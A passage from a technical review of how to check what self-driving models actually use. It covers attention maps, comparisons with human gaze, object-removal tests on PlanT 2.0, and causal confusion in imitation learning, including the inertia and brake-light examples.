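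The lane layout doesn't compress well because it is spread over the whole drawing. When Kim and Bansal forced it through the bottleneck, either the attention maps became diffuse again or the planning got worse. They therefore gave the planner a second, direct route to the lane layout and similar background, while information about other road users still has to pass through the bottleneck.

They also let each weight depend on a wider neighbourhood, so the network could distinguish a running pedestrian from one running towards a crossing. This made the planned paths more accurate and the maps sparser, but the bright areas tended to fall between objects. Adding the position code moved them back onto the objects but slightly reduced accuracy.

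To measure how concentrated a map is, Kim and Bansal used its entropy:

S = −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ

With natural logarithms, a map spread evenly over all 2,500 positions has an entropy of about 7.8, and one spread evenly over ten positions has an entropy of about 2.3. A map with low entropy is easier to read, but it may still highlight the wrong positions.

Kim and Bansal trained and tested the models on recorded driving, from a collection of more than 26 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Ordinary attention increased the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, while the bottleneck reduced it slightly compared with the original ChauffeurNet. The test was open-loop, and even the collision measure only checked whether the planned positions overlapped with other road users' recorded positions. Making the maps readable therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test,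 but whether the car would have driven any better is unknown.

### The dark oncoming lanes

Most of the maps that Kim and Bansal display look sensible. They are bright over stop signs, crossings, cars ahead and parked cars that narrow the street. When Kim and Bansal deleted the vehicles ahead from the drawing, the attention moved to a stop sign. When they changed a red light to green, the attention moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. Unlike removal tests, these experiments show a change in the map, not the plan.

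At some junctions, though, the maps were dark over the oncoming lanes, where a driver would look before turning. Kim and Bansal allow that the model may have failed to attend to something it needed, or that it may have used the lanes in a way the attention map didn't capture.

In their design, information about an oncoming car can reach the planner only through the bottleneck, so a position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing about the car. If the surrounding positions are dark too, the model probably has a blind spot. But information about the lane also reaches the planner by a direct route that has no attention weights, so the model could be using the lane layout even where the map is completely dark.

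A dark patch over an approaching car is much stronger evidence of a blind spot than a dark patch over an empty lane. A human driver has to look down a lane to find out that it is empty, but ChauffeurNet receives the whole drawing at once, and an empty lane contains no box to pass on. A developer could test for a blind spot by placing a car in the lane and checking whether the planned path changes. Kim and Bansal suggested using the maps to improve the driving model, but they didn't try it.

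Drivers know to check the oncoming lanes, so this omission was easy to notice. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people also notice spurious cues they aren't expecting.

### Recording where drivers look

Researchers can compare a model's attention map with drivers' eye movements, a standard that doesn't depend on one developer's idea of good driving. To do this, they turn an eye tracker's recordings into a heatmap over the video and compare the two maps.

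One way to collect gaze data is to fit an eye tracker to someone who is driving. The DR(eye)VE project did this and produced 555,000 video frames with gaze maps, according to *Gaze Focalization System for Driving Applications Using OpenFace 2.0 Toolkit*. But in *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver*, Palazzi, Solera and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can repeat a moment of real traffic, so each sequence has only one driver's gaze, and gaze is highly subjective. If that driver never looked at a cyclist, the recording can't show whether most drivers would have.

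The other way is to show recorded driving to people in a laboratory. The BDD-A dataset contains 1,232 videos of braking events, with the gaze of several viewers for each scene. The videos run from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it, according to *FSDAM* (Hamid, Cui and colleagues, 2025). Gaze can be averaged across viewers, but they aren't steering and have no reason to check a mirror. This seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in routine traffic. In *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on gaze recorded in the laboratory, and it predicted the gaze of people driving real cars as accurately as the best methods of the time.

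A driver who is about to turn left looks at different things from one who is going straight. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) examined four large public datasets, including DR(eye)VE and BDD-A, and identified the lack of public data with labels for the driver's task as the central problem. Without such labels, a developer may compare a model's attention during a turn with the gaze of a person who was not turning.

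If drivers consistently look at a child on the kerb and the model's attention map is dark there, the child may be a blind spot for the model. If the map is bright over a hedge that no driver looks at, the hedge may be a spurious cue. The first mismatch is better evidence than the second, because people look directly at only a small part of the visual information they use.

### How closely models match human gaze

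Ryu and Wallraven (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared people with five general models of images and text, none of them built to drive. They took 100 traffic videos, half of which ended in an accident, and cut each into five overlapping two-second clips. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of thirty licensed drivers as they watched the clips and judged whether an accident was about to happen. The models got the same task.

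People's F1 score rose from 0.46 on clips ending 4.5 seconds before the event to 0.88 on clips ending half a second before it. The two best models scored higher than people on the earliest clips, at about 0.55, but reached only 0.62 on the last.

For the attention comparison, Ryu and Wallraven divided each frame into seven categories, such as vehicles, people, road and sky. They ranked the categories by how much attention each received relative to its area, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the number of category pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total of 21 pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings. At every stage, people's rankings agreed more with one another than with those of InternVL-3, the best open model.

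It is hard to diagnose the model from that result. The categories don't distinguish one vehicle from another, so a model that attended to a parked van while the drivers watched an oncoming car could still get a perfect score. Some of the mismatch may also come from the model's saliency maps, which were made by multiplying the input by its gradient, a method that gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

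Ryu and Wallraven also checked whether the models agreed more with human gaze on the clips they judged correctly. They found a significant difference in only one of six conditions, normal driving with a written hint about where to look, and in none of the accident conditions. In that one condition, the average τ was 0.48 for the more accurate group and 0.36 for the less accurate one, which means roughly 74% and 68% of pairs were in the same order. If the six comparisons are independent, there is about a 6% chance that at least one would reach the reported level (p < 0.01) by luck alone.

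Hints such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" improved the models' predictions by about 7%. Emphasising the parts of the video where people had looked improved them by about 4% for the open models and under 1% for the closed ones. Neither kind of guidance appeared to bring InternVL-3's attention closer to human gaze. In an earlier experiment on accidents in virtual reality, *Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025) found that models could predict accidents accurately with little or no alignment with human attention. On this evidence, a mismatch with human gaze is a poor predictor of error.

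*最新研究:清华AIR团队揭示人类与智驾算法视觉注意力的本质差异* (青山, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes a study by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. The researchers recorded the gaze of expert and novice drivers during tasks that included looking for hazards and anomalies, then added human attention to several models, including the driving model UniAD. They concluded that people and models differ mainly in the meaning they give to parts of a scene, and much less in where their attention falls. If so, comparing two heatmaps would miss the main difference. The researchers reported that human attention from the stage when drivers check what they have noticed helped close the gap, but the Huanqiu report gives no closed-loop driving results.

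In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) had GPT-4o and other models predict where people would look in scenes with potential risks, and the predictions broadly matched recorded gaze. The models may be a cheap substitute for an eye tracker. But a model can predict where a person would look without using those regions in its own decisions, so these predictions can't reveal a blind spot in a driving model.

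### Why gaze is not a ground truth

Drivers see sharply only in the fovea, the small central region of the visual field. In their review of drivers' attention, Kotseruba and Tsotsos put it at 2 degrees across, in a field more than 200 degrees wide. At a distance of 20 metres, it covers about 70 centimetres. The rest is peripheral vision, which is less detailed. Experienced drivers can still keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, although they respond slowly when a car ahead brakes. A driving model may therefore attend strongly to lane lines that drivers rarely look at directly, and both may be using the lines well.

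People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes, and they remember what they saw a moment ago. A driver who has just checked a crossing may be looking at a road sign while still taking the crossing into account. A model that works from single images keeps nothing from earlier ones, so it has to process the crossing again in every image.

Gaze recordings include bad habits too. Bright, moving billboards distract drivers, and new drivers often haven't learned where to look, so a model whose attention differs from theirs may be correct. This is a problem both for developers who train a model's attention on gaze and for those who only use gaze to check it.

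Finally, drivers and driving models don't receive the same information. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that drivers check the speedometer more often when they prioritize maintaining their speed. Many driving models receive their speed as a number, which has no location in the camera image. A driver must also glance at a mirror to see behind, while a model with cameras all around receives the front and rear views together. Most gaze datasets record only a narrow view of the road ahead, so they contain no human gaze to compare with the attention such a model gives to its rear cameras.

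## Testing whether attended objects affect the driving

To test whether an attended object affects the steering or speed, a developer has to remove it from the scene and run the model again. An attention map shows only where the model took information from, and a comparison with human gaze shows only whether a person would have looked there too.

### Masking the bright regions

In driving, this removal test goes back to Kim and Canny, who applied it to the regions their attention maps highlighted. Their procedure has four steps:

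1. Scatter 500 points over the image at random, with more of them landing where the map is brighter. Each point also carries a time, so one region can span several video frames.
2. Group the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that collects closely packed points into clusters and discards isolated ones.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster and set every pixel inside it to zero, which turns the region black.
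4. Run the network on the altered image and measure how much its steering error grows, taking the human driver's steering as correct.

If masking a cluster has no effect, the researchers delete it from the map. In the Comma.ai recordings, about seven hours of highway and city driving by day and night, 62% of the attended clusters had no causal effect. In the HCE recordings, about an hour of daytime highway driving, 58% had none. A developer who picked a bright region at random from the original maps would therefore be more likely than not to pick one that the steering didn't depend on.

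The percentages are rough because Kim and Canny give no cut-off for how large an effect must be for a cluster to count as causal. Their training may also have raised the share of non-causal clusters. It included an optional penalty that encourages the network to spread its attention over more of the image, which probably leads it to attend to some things it doesn't need.

Using steering error as the measure is a problem for debugging, because the error can stay the same when the output changes. Suppose the human steers straight ahead and the network steers 2 degrees to the left. If masking a region makes the network steer 2 degrees to the right, the output has moved by 4 degrees, but the error is still 2 degrees. It is safer to record the change in the output, including its direction.

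The procedure also begins with the bright regions, so it can't reveal a dark region that the network relies on. In the earlier example of a map with one weight of 0.09 and 199 weights of 0.005, about 46 of the 500 points would land on the bright block and only two or three on each of the others, where DBSCAN may discard them. Kim and Canny used the test to simplify the maps and did not change the network. All their measurements were open-loop.

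### Two meanings of "spurious"

Kim and Canny call the clusters without an effect "spurious", meaning that the network attended to these regions but didn't use them. This differs from a spurious cue, which a model uses but shouldn't, like the roadside grass that Pomerleau's Humvee steered by. On an ordinary road, masking the grass would have made the steering worse, so this test would have kept the grass in the map as a causal region.

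If the network was following a misleading cue at the bridge, masking that cue might have improved the steering instead of increasing the error. A test that keeps only regions whose masking increases the error would then have discarded the region that caused the swerve.

A removal test can show that a model uses an object, but the developer has to decide whether it should. If removing a pedestrian on a crossing changes nothing, the model may have a blind spot. If removing a billboard makes the car brake harder, the billboard may be a spurious cue. Attention to a region that is irrelevant to the driving and has no effect on it is harmless and doesn't need fixing.

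### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who work on language models have also argued over whether a model uses what it attends to. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results concern recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from each word to the next, after which an attention layer weighs the words.

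They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. For one such measure, they deleted each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by deletion. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. For negative film reviews, the average was 0.30, which means that attention and deletion put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

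Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should produce a different prediction. When they shuffled the weights at random among the words, the output often barely changed. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste", but shuffling typically moved the score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They even constructed weights that emphasized quite different words, such as "was", and left the prediction effectively unchanged.

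In a simpler network, which processes each word separately before averaging them, attention agreed much better with the effects of deleting words, with Kendall's τ about 0.375 higher on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is worse in the recurrent network because it mixes the words before attending to them, so the weight on "waste" also reflects the words around it. The later layers of a transformer have the same problem.

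Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace constructed their alternative weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace detached those parts and chose new weights separately for each text. Finding one alternative set of weights also doesn't show that the original set is meaningless, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

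Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the learned attention weights carried any information. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and they fixed in advance how much each word would count. The task was to tell from hospital discharge notes whether a patient had diabetes. The simple network's F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with weights from the original recurrent network, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to give similar predictions while attending differently. The original network had therefore learned something about which words matter.

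But Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments also produced whole networks that predicted equally well with clearly different attention, although the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace had reported. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found the comparison with word deletion convincing.

They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which gives a person a sensible account of the decision, or a faithful one, which describes what the network actually did. A developer who is about to change a driving model needs a faithful explanation, so the weak agreement between attention and deletion matters more here than the argument over constructed weights. That weak agreement was found in recurrent text models and may not hold for driving models, but it is a reason to test them.

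*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, doesn't expect the debate to be settled soon. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and studied whether the maps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation even in those tasks. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great care but says attention can reveal a fault when a model focuses on the wrong part of its input. Kim and Canny's percentages are a reason for caution even then, because focusing on the wrong part isn't a fault if the model doesn't use that part.

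### The favourable evidence from PlanT

In driving, the best evidence for attention comes from the original *PlanT*, which reports that the planner's attention can pick out the most relevant object in a scene, even a distant one. The paper compares the transformer with PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same information as an image, and finds that attention identifies relevant objects more reliably. *Supplementary Material for PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) adds that PlanCNN's visualisations were inconsistent from one moment to the next.

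Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe an indirect test of whether PlanT attended to relevant objects. A rule-based expert drove the car while receiving only the object with the highest attention at each moment. If the expert avoided collisions, PlanT had attended to a relevant object.

This measures whether PlanT attends to what another driver, the expert, needs, regardless of what PlanT itself plans to do. If PlanT attends strongly to a stopped lorry but plans to drive into it, its attention still gets a perfect score, because the expert is shown the lorry, brakes and avoids the crash. The expert also sees only one object at a time, so the test can't show whether PlanT's attention would find two objects that both matter. The PlanT team used the measure to compare planners and didn't use it to repair one.

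### Attention against human labels

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They took 409 clips, each 13 seconds long, from CARLA drives and showed them in a top-down view to 188 people who reported holding a US driving licence. For each clip, participants imagined taking over the car at the end and marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for. Each clip was judged by at least five people.

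The scoring used average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the important objects ahead of the others. A perfect ranking scores 1. PlanT's attention scored 0.572. Ranking the objects by their distance from the car, which requires no neural network, did slightly better, at 0.630. Gupta and colleagues explain that PlanT plans only a short way ahead and usually gives high attention to just a few of the nearest objects.

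They also tried a removal test with another driving model, LAV. They deleted each vehicle from the laser scan and measured how far LAV's planned path moved. This test scored 0.466, lower than attention.

The result shows that a low removal score doesn't prove an object is unimportant, but it doesn't show that removal tests are a poor guide to what a model uses. The people marked everything they would watch, including vehicles that might become dangerous. A car in the next lane that could cut in deserves watching, but deleting it may not change the plan at that moment.

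To cover such cases, Gupta and colleagues also checked whether each vehicle's path would come too close to the ego vehicle's if that vehicle stopped hard, sped up or changed lanes. The combined score reached 0.710. But the added check only compares paths, without rerunning the driving model, so it estimates how dangerous a vehicle could be rather than whether it affects the model's plan.

### Removing every object from 80,000 scenes

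Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran the most direct test of attention in a driving model, measuring how each object affected the same model whose attention they were checking. They let PlanT 2.0 drive in two CARLA towns, with a second simulator, SUMO, controlling the traffic, and saved more than 80,000 moments as separate scenes. In each scene, they removed every object the planner receives, one at a time, ran the planner again and compared the new plan with the original. The planner receives objects up to 50 metres behind the car and further ahead.

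Removing an object can change the planned speed, the planned path or both. A slow van makes the car brake on a road with one lane in each direction, while on a wider road it may make the car change lanes at full speed. The relevance formula therefore takes whichever effect is larger:

R = max(speed change / 2.0 m/s, path change / 1.5 m)

The path change is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1.

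Suppose PlanT 2.0 plans to drive at 5 m/s behind a slow van. With the van removed, it plans 9 m/s and the path moves by 0.3 metres. The speed term is 4 / 2.0 = 2.0 and the path term is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. R, the larger of the two, is 2.0, so the van is relevant. Now suppose removing a parked car raises the speed by 0.6 m/s and moves the path by 1.2 metres. The terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so R is 0.8 and the parked car is not relevant.

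The divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 gives slightly different plans when the same objects arrive in a different order, although the order has no meaning. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each divisor at their 99th percentile, so only about one reordering in a hundred changes the speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 metres. They treat the effect as measurement noise, but it is also a small weakness in the planner that nobody would have suspected from an attention map.

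### From attention scores to a list of objects

Each object is either relevant or not, but attention scores only rank the objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cut off the ranking at the first large drop in score. They divide each object's attention score by the next one down, find the first object whose ratio exceeds a threshold β, and select that object and everything ranked above it.

For example, four objects might have scores of 6, 5, 2 and 1.9. The ratios between consecutive scores are 1.2, 2.5 and about 1.05. If β is 1.1, the first ratio exceeds it, so the rule selects only the top object. If β is 2.0, the second ratio is the first to exceed it, so the rule selects the top two. If β is 3, no ratio is large enough and the rule selects nothing. The rule therefore nearly always selects something when β is low and often selects nothing when β is high.

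They applied the rule to the three ways of combining attention across layers (the last layer alone, the sum over all layers and heads, and rollout). The last layer had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. The sum found more of the relevant objects than rollout but also made more false selections. None of the three found every relevant object at any threshold, and the thresholds that improved precision reduced recall for all of them.

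Lusvarghi and Gozalvez break down the sum method's results by road. They report recall at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0, the values at which each was highest.

| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Junction, one lane each way | Junction, several lanes each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
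| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On a straight road with one lane in each direction and one relevant object, the method almost always finds the object from attention. With two relevant objects, recall is about 48%, close to the 50% the method would get by finding exactly one of them in every scene.

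Some of those misses may come from the selection rule. In the example with scores of 6, 5, 2 and 1.9, the top two objects might both be relevant. With β at 1.1, the rule selects only the first, but a developer looking at the map would see two bright objects and two dim ones. The way the score is calculated may also cause some misses, because path tokens count for far more than speed tokens. The 48% is a fair measure of this automatic method of reading attention, but perhaps not of attention itself.

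Precision was low everywhere. Roughly three quarters or more of the selected objects on straight roads, and about half at junctions, had no effect above the noise floor. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that precision is higher at junctions because more of the surrounding traffic conflicts with the car's route there, so any selected object is more likely to affect the driving. Some of the false selections probably had real effects that were too small to exceed the noise floor.

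Even when all three methods found every relevant object, the contrast in attention between relevant and irrelevant objects was weak. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant objects in the same scene. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for relevance than for attention. PlanT 2.0 spreads its attention over all the objects, including those it doesn't need.

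### The car ahead

Recall is high on simple roads because attention tends to concentrate on the object directly in front of the car. On a straight single-lane road, that is usually the only object that can affect the plan.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 picked up this tendency from PDM-Lite, the programmed expert it learned to imitate. PDM-Lite sets its speed with a formula that uses the distance and relative speed of the object ahead, so the car ahead is a good predictor of the expert's speed in much of the training data. The network learned to attend to that car, and it still does so when the car is moving away and deleting it would change nothing. That fits the low precision of 27.9% on the same roads where recall was 98.3%. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to train the planner on a different expert and see whether the tendency disappears.

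In one junction scene, the attention method selected a car directly ahead that was already leaving the junction, and removing it had no significant effect. The method didn't select a second car that was crossing the ego vehicle's path, although removing that car did change the plan. On a multi-lane road, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes and forced the ego vehicle to slow down, but the method selected only the one in the ego vehicle's lane.

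A developer who relied on the attention map of the junction would conclude that PlanT 2.0 had a blind spot for crossing traffic. They might then collect hundreds of examples of crossing cars and retrain the planner to correct a fault it didn't have in this scene. The study counted an object as relevant only if the planner had used it, so none of the relevant objects that attention missed was a blind spot.

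The preference for the car ahead may also explain why attention did well in the original PlanT test. A rule-based driver often needs information about the car in front, so a planner that usually attends to that car will often pass it the right object, whether or not the planner uses the car in its own plan.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez call for better ways of estimating relevance. They didn't change PlanT 2.0, so there was no repaired planner to retest.

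### Inputs the model has never seen

Removal tests can mislead too. When Kim and Canny blacked out part of a road image, they gave the network a picture unlike anything in its training data. The black shape adds sharp edges and might resemble a shadow or a dark vehicle, so if the steering changes, the cause may be either the shape itself or the loss of what it covered. The mask may account for the effect of some of the 38% of Comma.ai clusters that appeared to matter.

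To separate the two explanations, the developer can run a control by masking a patch of the same size and shape that contains nothing of interest, such as an empty stretch of roadside. If that changes the steering just as much, the first result is weak evidence that the object itself affects the driving. The developer can also fill the region with plausible road or sky, although the filling can introduce its own errors.

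Kim and Canny also considered masking the network's internal features instead of the pixels. This would save computation, because the convolutional layers wouldn't have to run again for every mask. But they point out that the feature grid is too coarse to separate one car or lane marking from another.

Removing objects from laser scans raises the same difficulty. In a scene that Gupta and colleagues list among their failures, removing a black truck made LAV plan to slow down, when one would expect the opposite. They attribute this to an error in LAV's planning and suggest that such cases can help developers find situations where a driving model fails. The deletion itself might also be responsible, because the truck had blocked the laser and the scan contains no points from the road behind it. Deleting the truck's own points therefore gives LAV a blank area that no real scan of an open road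 would contain. Gupta's team didn't investigate the case further or repair LAV.

Deleting an object from an object list leaves no blank area or black shape, but it can still produce an odd scene. If a developer deletes the first car in a queue, the cars behind it remain stationary with nothing in front of them. The planner may still stop because it has learned that stationary cars signal an obstruction, and the deleted car then appears to have had no effect.

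### Effects too small or too late to count

The noise floors in the relevance formula are high. Suppose a child at the kerb makes the planner choose 6.5 m/s instead of 8 m/s. If the path stays the same, this 1.5 m/s change gives R = 0.75, so the child counts as irrelevant. Yet at a braking rate of 6 m/s², the car needs 3.5 metres to stop from the lower speed and 5.3 metres from the higher one, and those extra 1.8 metres could decide whether it hits the child.

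The path term can also hide effects because it averages over 20 points. If an object shifts only the last five points, by an average of 4 metres, the average change over the whole path is 1 metre. That is below the 1.5-metre floor, even though the far end of the path has moved by more than the width of a car.

Lowering the noise floor would make more of these effects detectable. Since the noise comes from the order of the objects, a developer could run each scene with the objects in many random orders and average the plans. If the variations are independent, averaging over 16 orders reduces the noise's standard deviation to a quarter.

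The test can also miss effects that appear later. PlanT 2.0 derives its speed from the positions it plans for 0.75 and 1 second ahead, and a cyclist who will cross the car's path in four seconds may not affect those positions yet. To find out whether the planner responds in time, the developer has to repeat the test at later moments, or remove the cyclist in a closed-loop test and let the car drive on.

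### Two causes where one would do

A removal test can also miss an object that would have been enough to cause the action. Suppose a car is approaching a red light with a stationary vehicle at the stop line. Either one would make the planner stop, so the planned speed is zero whether the developer deletes the vehicle, the light or neither. Both objects therefore get a relevance of zero, although a planner that ignored both would not stop.

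By contrast, the two slow vehicles on the multi-lane road each blocked one lane, so deleting either would open a way past. Both were necessary for the slowdown, so removing them one at a time detected both.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed only one object at a time, which may have affected their results. None of their straight single-lane scenes contained two relevant objects, and they say this fits the expectation that only the vehicle directly ahead influences the driving there. But a queue would give the same result even if the planner took account of several vehicles, because removing the second car changes nothing while the first is still there.

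Removing objects in pairs would uncover most of these cases, but it takes many more runs of the planner. A scene with 20 objects needs 21 runs for single removals, including one with nothing removed, and another 190 for all the pairs. Renz and colleagues report that the largest version of the original PlanT, which has about as many parameters as PlanT 2.0, takes 10.8 milliseconds per run on one graphics card. At that speed, single removals take about 0.23 seconds per scene, or five hours for 80,000 scenes. Adding the pairs would raise this to about 2.3 seconds per scene and more than two days in total. A developer can avoid most of the extra work by testing pairs only in scenes where the planner brakes or swerves and no single removal changes the plan.

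## Shortcuts learned by imitation, and which of them a map shows

A removal test needs an object to delete from the scene, such as a parked car. Some shortcuts that driving models learn from an expert depend instead on the self-driving car's speed, its angle on the road, or what it did a moment ago. A developer can't delete these, and an attention map often has no place to show them.

### Why copying an expert breeds shortcuts

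Any network that learns from examples can pick up spurious cues. Imitation learning adds another source of them, because the expert's actions change what the expert sees next. A driver who starts braking is moving more slowly a moment later and is usually still braking, so falling speed predicts braking very well in the recordings, although it is a result of braking and not a reason to brake.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account of this problem. In causal confusion, a network bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. At each moment t, the model observes variables X₁ to Xₙ, only some of which influence the expert's action Aₜ. The rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action affect all of the current variables, so a nuisance variable can correlate strongly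 with Aₜ without influencing it.

Testing on more recordings from the same expert doesn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation holds there too and the network scores well. The correlation breaks down only when the network drives, because its own actions then produce the next observation. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the typical result as low open-loop error with poor closed-loop performance.

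### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two networks of the same design that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so model A learns to brake when the light is on, while model B learns to brake for the pedestrian ahead. Both have a low training error. On the road, model A lacks the cue to start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

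De Haan and colleagues use the brake light example to illustrate a warning sign that a developer can look for without any map: a model that receives more information but drives worse. They did not build the two models or find this fault in a deployed car.

### Experiments with the previous action

To see whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues used five standard control tasks: MountainCar (getting a car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, one network also received the expert's previous action as an extra input, while the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one network saw the previous action as a small digit on the screen, while the other saw the unaltered screen.

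All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not seen. But as the number of demonstrations grew, only the networks that weren't given the previous action reliably approached the expert's score. The others needed far more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra digit predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

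De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results that Dequan Wang's team obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 instead of 0.99. But when driving, the network with this history covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although both collision figures varied widely. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't show which part of the history led to the worse driving.

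*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form the copycat problem. A network that sees several past moments can work out what the expert just did and repeat it, and in the recordings the repeated action is correct most of the time.

### Finding the causes by intervention

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train a network that can work with any selection of its inputs, then find out by experiment which selection performs best. A mask G contains a 1 for each variable the network may use and a 0 for each one it may not. The procedure is as follows:

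1. During training, draw a new mask at random for each example. Set the excluded variables to zero and give the network both the remaining variables and the mask.
2. Let the trained network perform the task with various masks, and record the total score for each attempt.
3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each variable raises or lowers the score, and favour the better variables when choosing the next mask.
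4. Keep the mask with the highest estimated score.

In the brake-light example, a mask that excludes the light but includes the pedestrian should score best, because the car then brakes in time. With 30 variables there are 2³⁰ possible masks, more than a billion, but the regression keeps the search manageable because it has only one coefficient per variable and a constant. Instead of the second step, one can collect situations in which the masks lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do in them.

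On MountainCar and Hopper, the procedure found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. It also raised the scores on Pong and UpNDown to those of comparable networks without the extra digit. Asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games.

The method depends on each variable representing a separate factor. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed every screen into 30 or 50 numbers, using another network that encourages this separation. When they mixed the variables in MountainCar, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A street scene is much harder to separate into factors than Pong. Trial runs also require the model to act on bad masks, so a car would need a simulator.

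De Haan and colleagues made the repair and retested it only in what they call "somewhat simpler synthetic settings", not in realistic driving. Pfrommer and colleagues later developed a method that identifies nuisance variables by varying the starting state, without asking the expert or scoring trial runs, but they tried it only on two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

### The car that stays stopped

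*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case of causal confusion in simulated driving. The model receives a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always remains still at the next moment. For example, if the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten images per second, about 300 images are recorded at zero speed, and the expert presses the accelerator in only the last few. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" would be right for about 99% of these images.

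When the model drives, this rule keeps a stopped car from moving again. The speed is zero, so the model doesn't accelerate, and the speed stays at zero. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem. They attributed a failure to it if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time limit.

Among models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of episodes that failed through inertia grew with the amount of data. Extra hours with the same expert in the same town contain more waiting at lights, and zero speed correlates just as strongly with no throttle. In most conditions, the models trained on only 10 hours drove best.

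As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This requires it to pick up visual information related to speed, such as the state of a traffic light or the free space ahead, so it can rely less on the speed input. They retested the network in closed loop on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark in which any substantial collision ends the episode. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The last gain is uncertain because the standard deviations over three runs were 4 and 8 percentage points. Cars still got stuck with the extra task, and Codevilla and colleagues say it is not a final solution.

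### Moving, removing and turning objects in PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's speed out of PlanT 2.0's inputs because of causal confusion, after preliminary experiments in which including it did more harm than good. However, the model then used the speed limit in its place. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, they changed only the speed limit, from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. At higher limits, the model planned to stop closer to the pedestrian, apparently because it treated a high limit as a sign that the car was travelling fast and needed a long distance to brake. A car that was already moving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even speed up, as it approached the pedestrian.

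PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could have read its attention maps. Instead, they changed the scenes and observed the plan. (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez later showed that the maps are an unreliable guide to which objects this model uses.)

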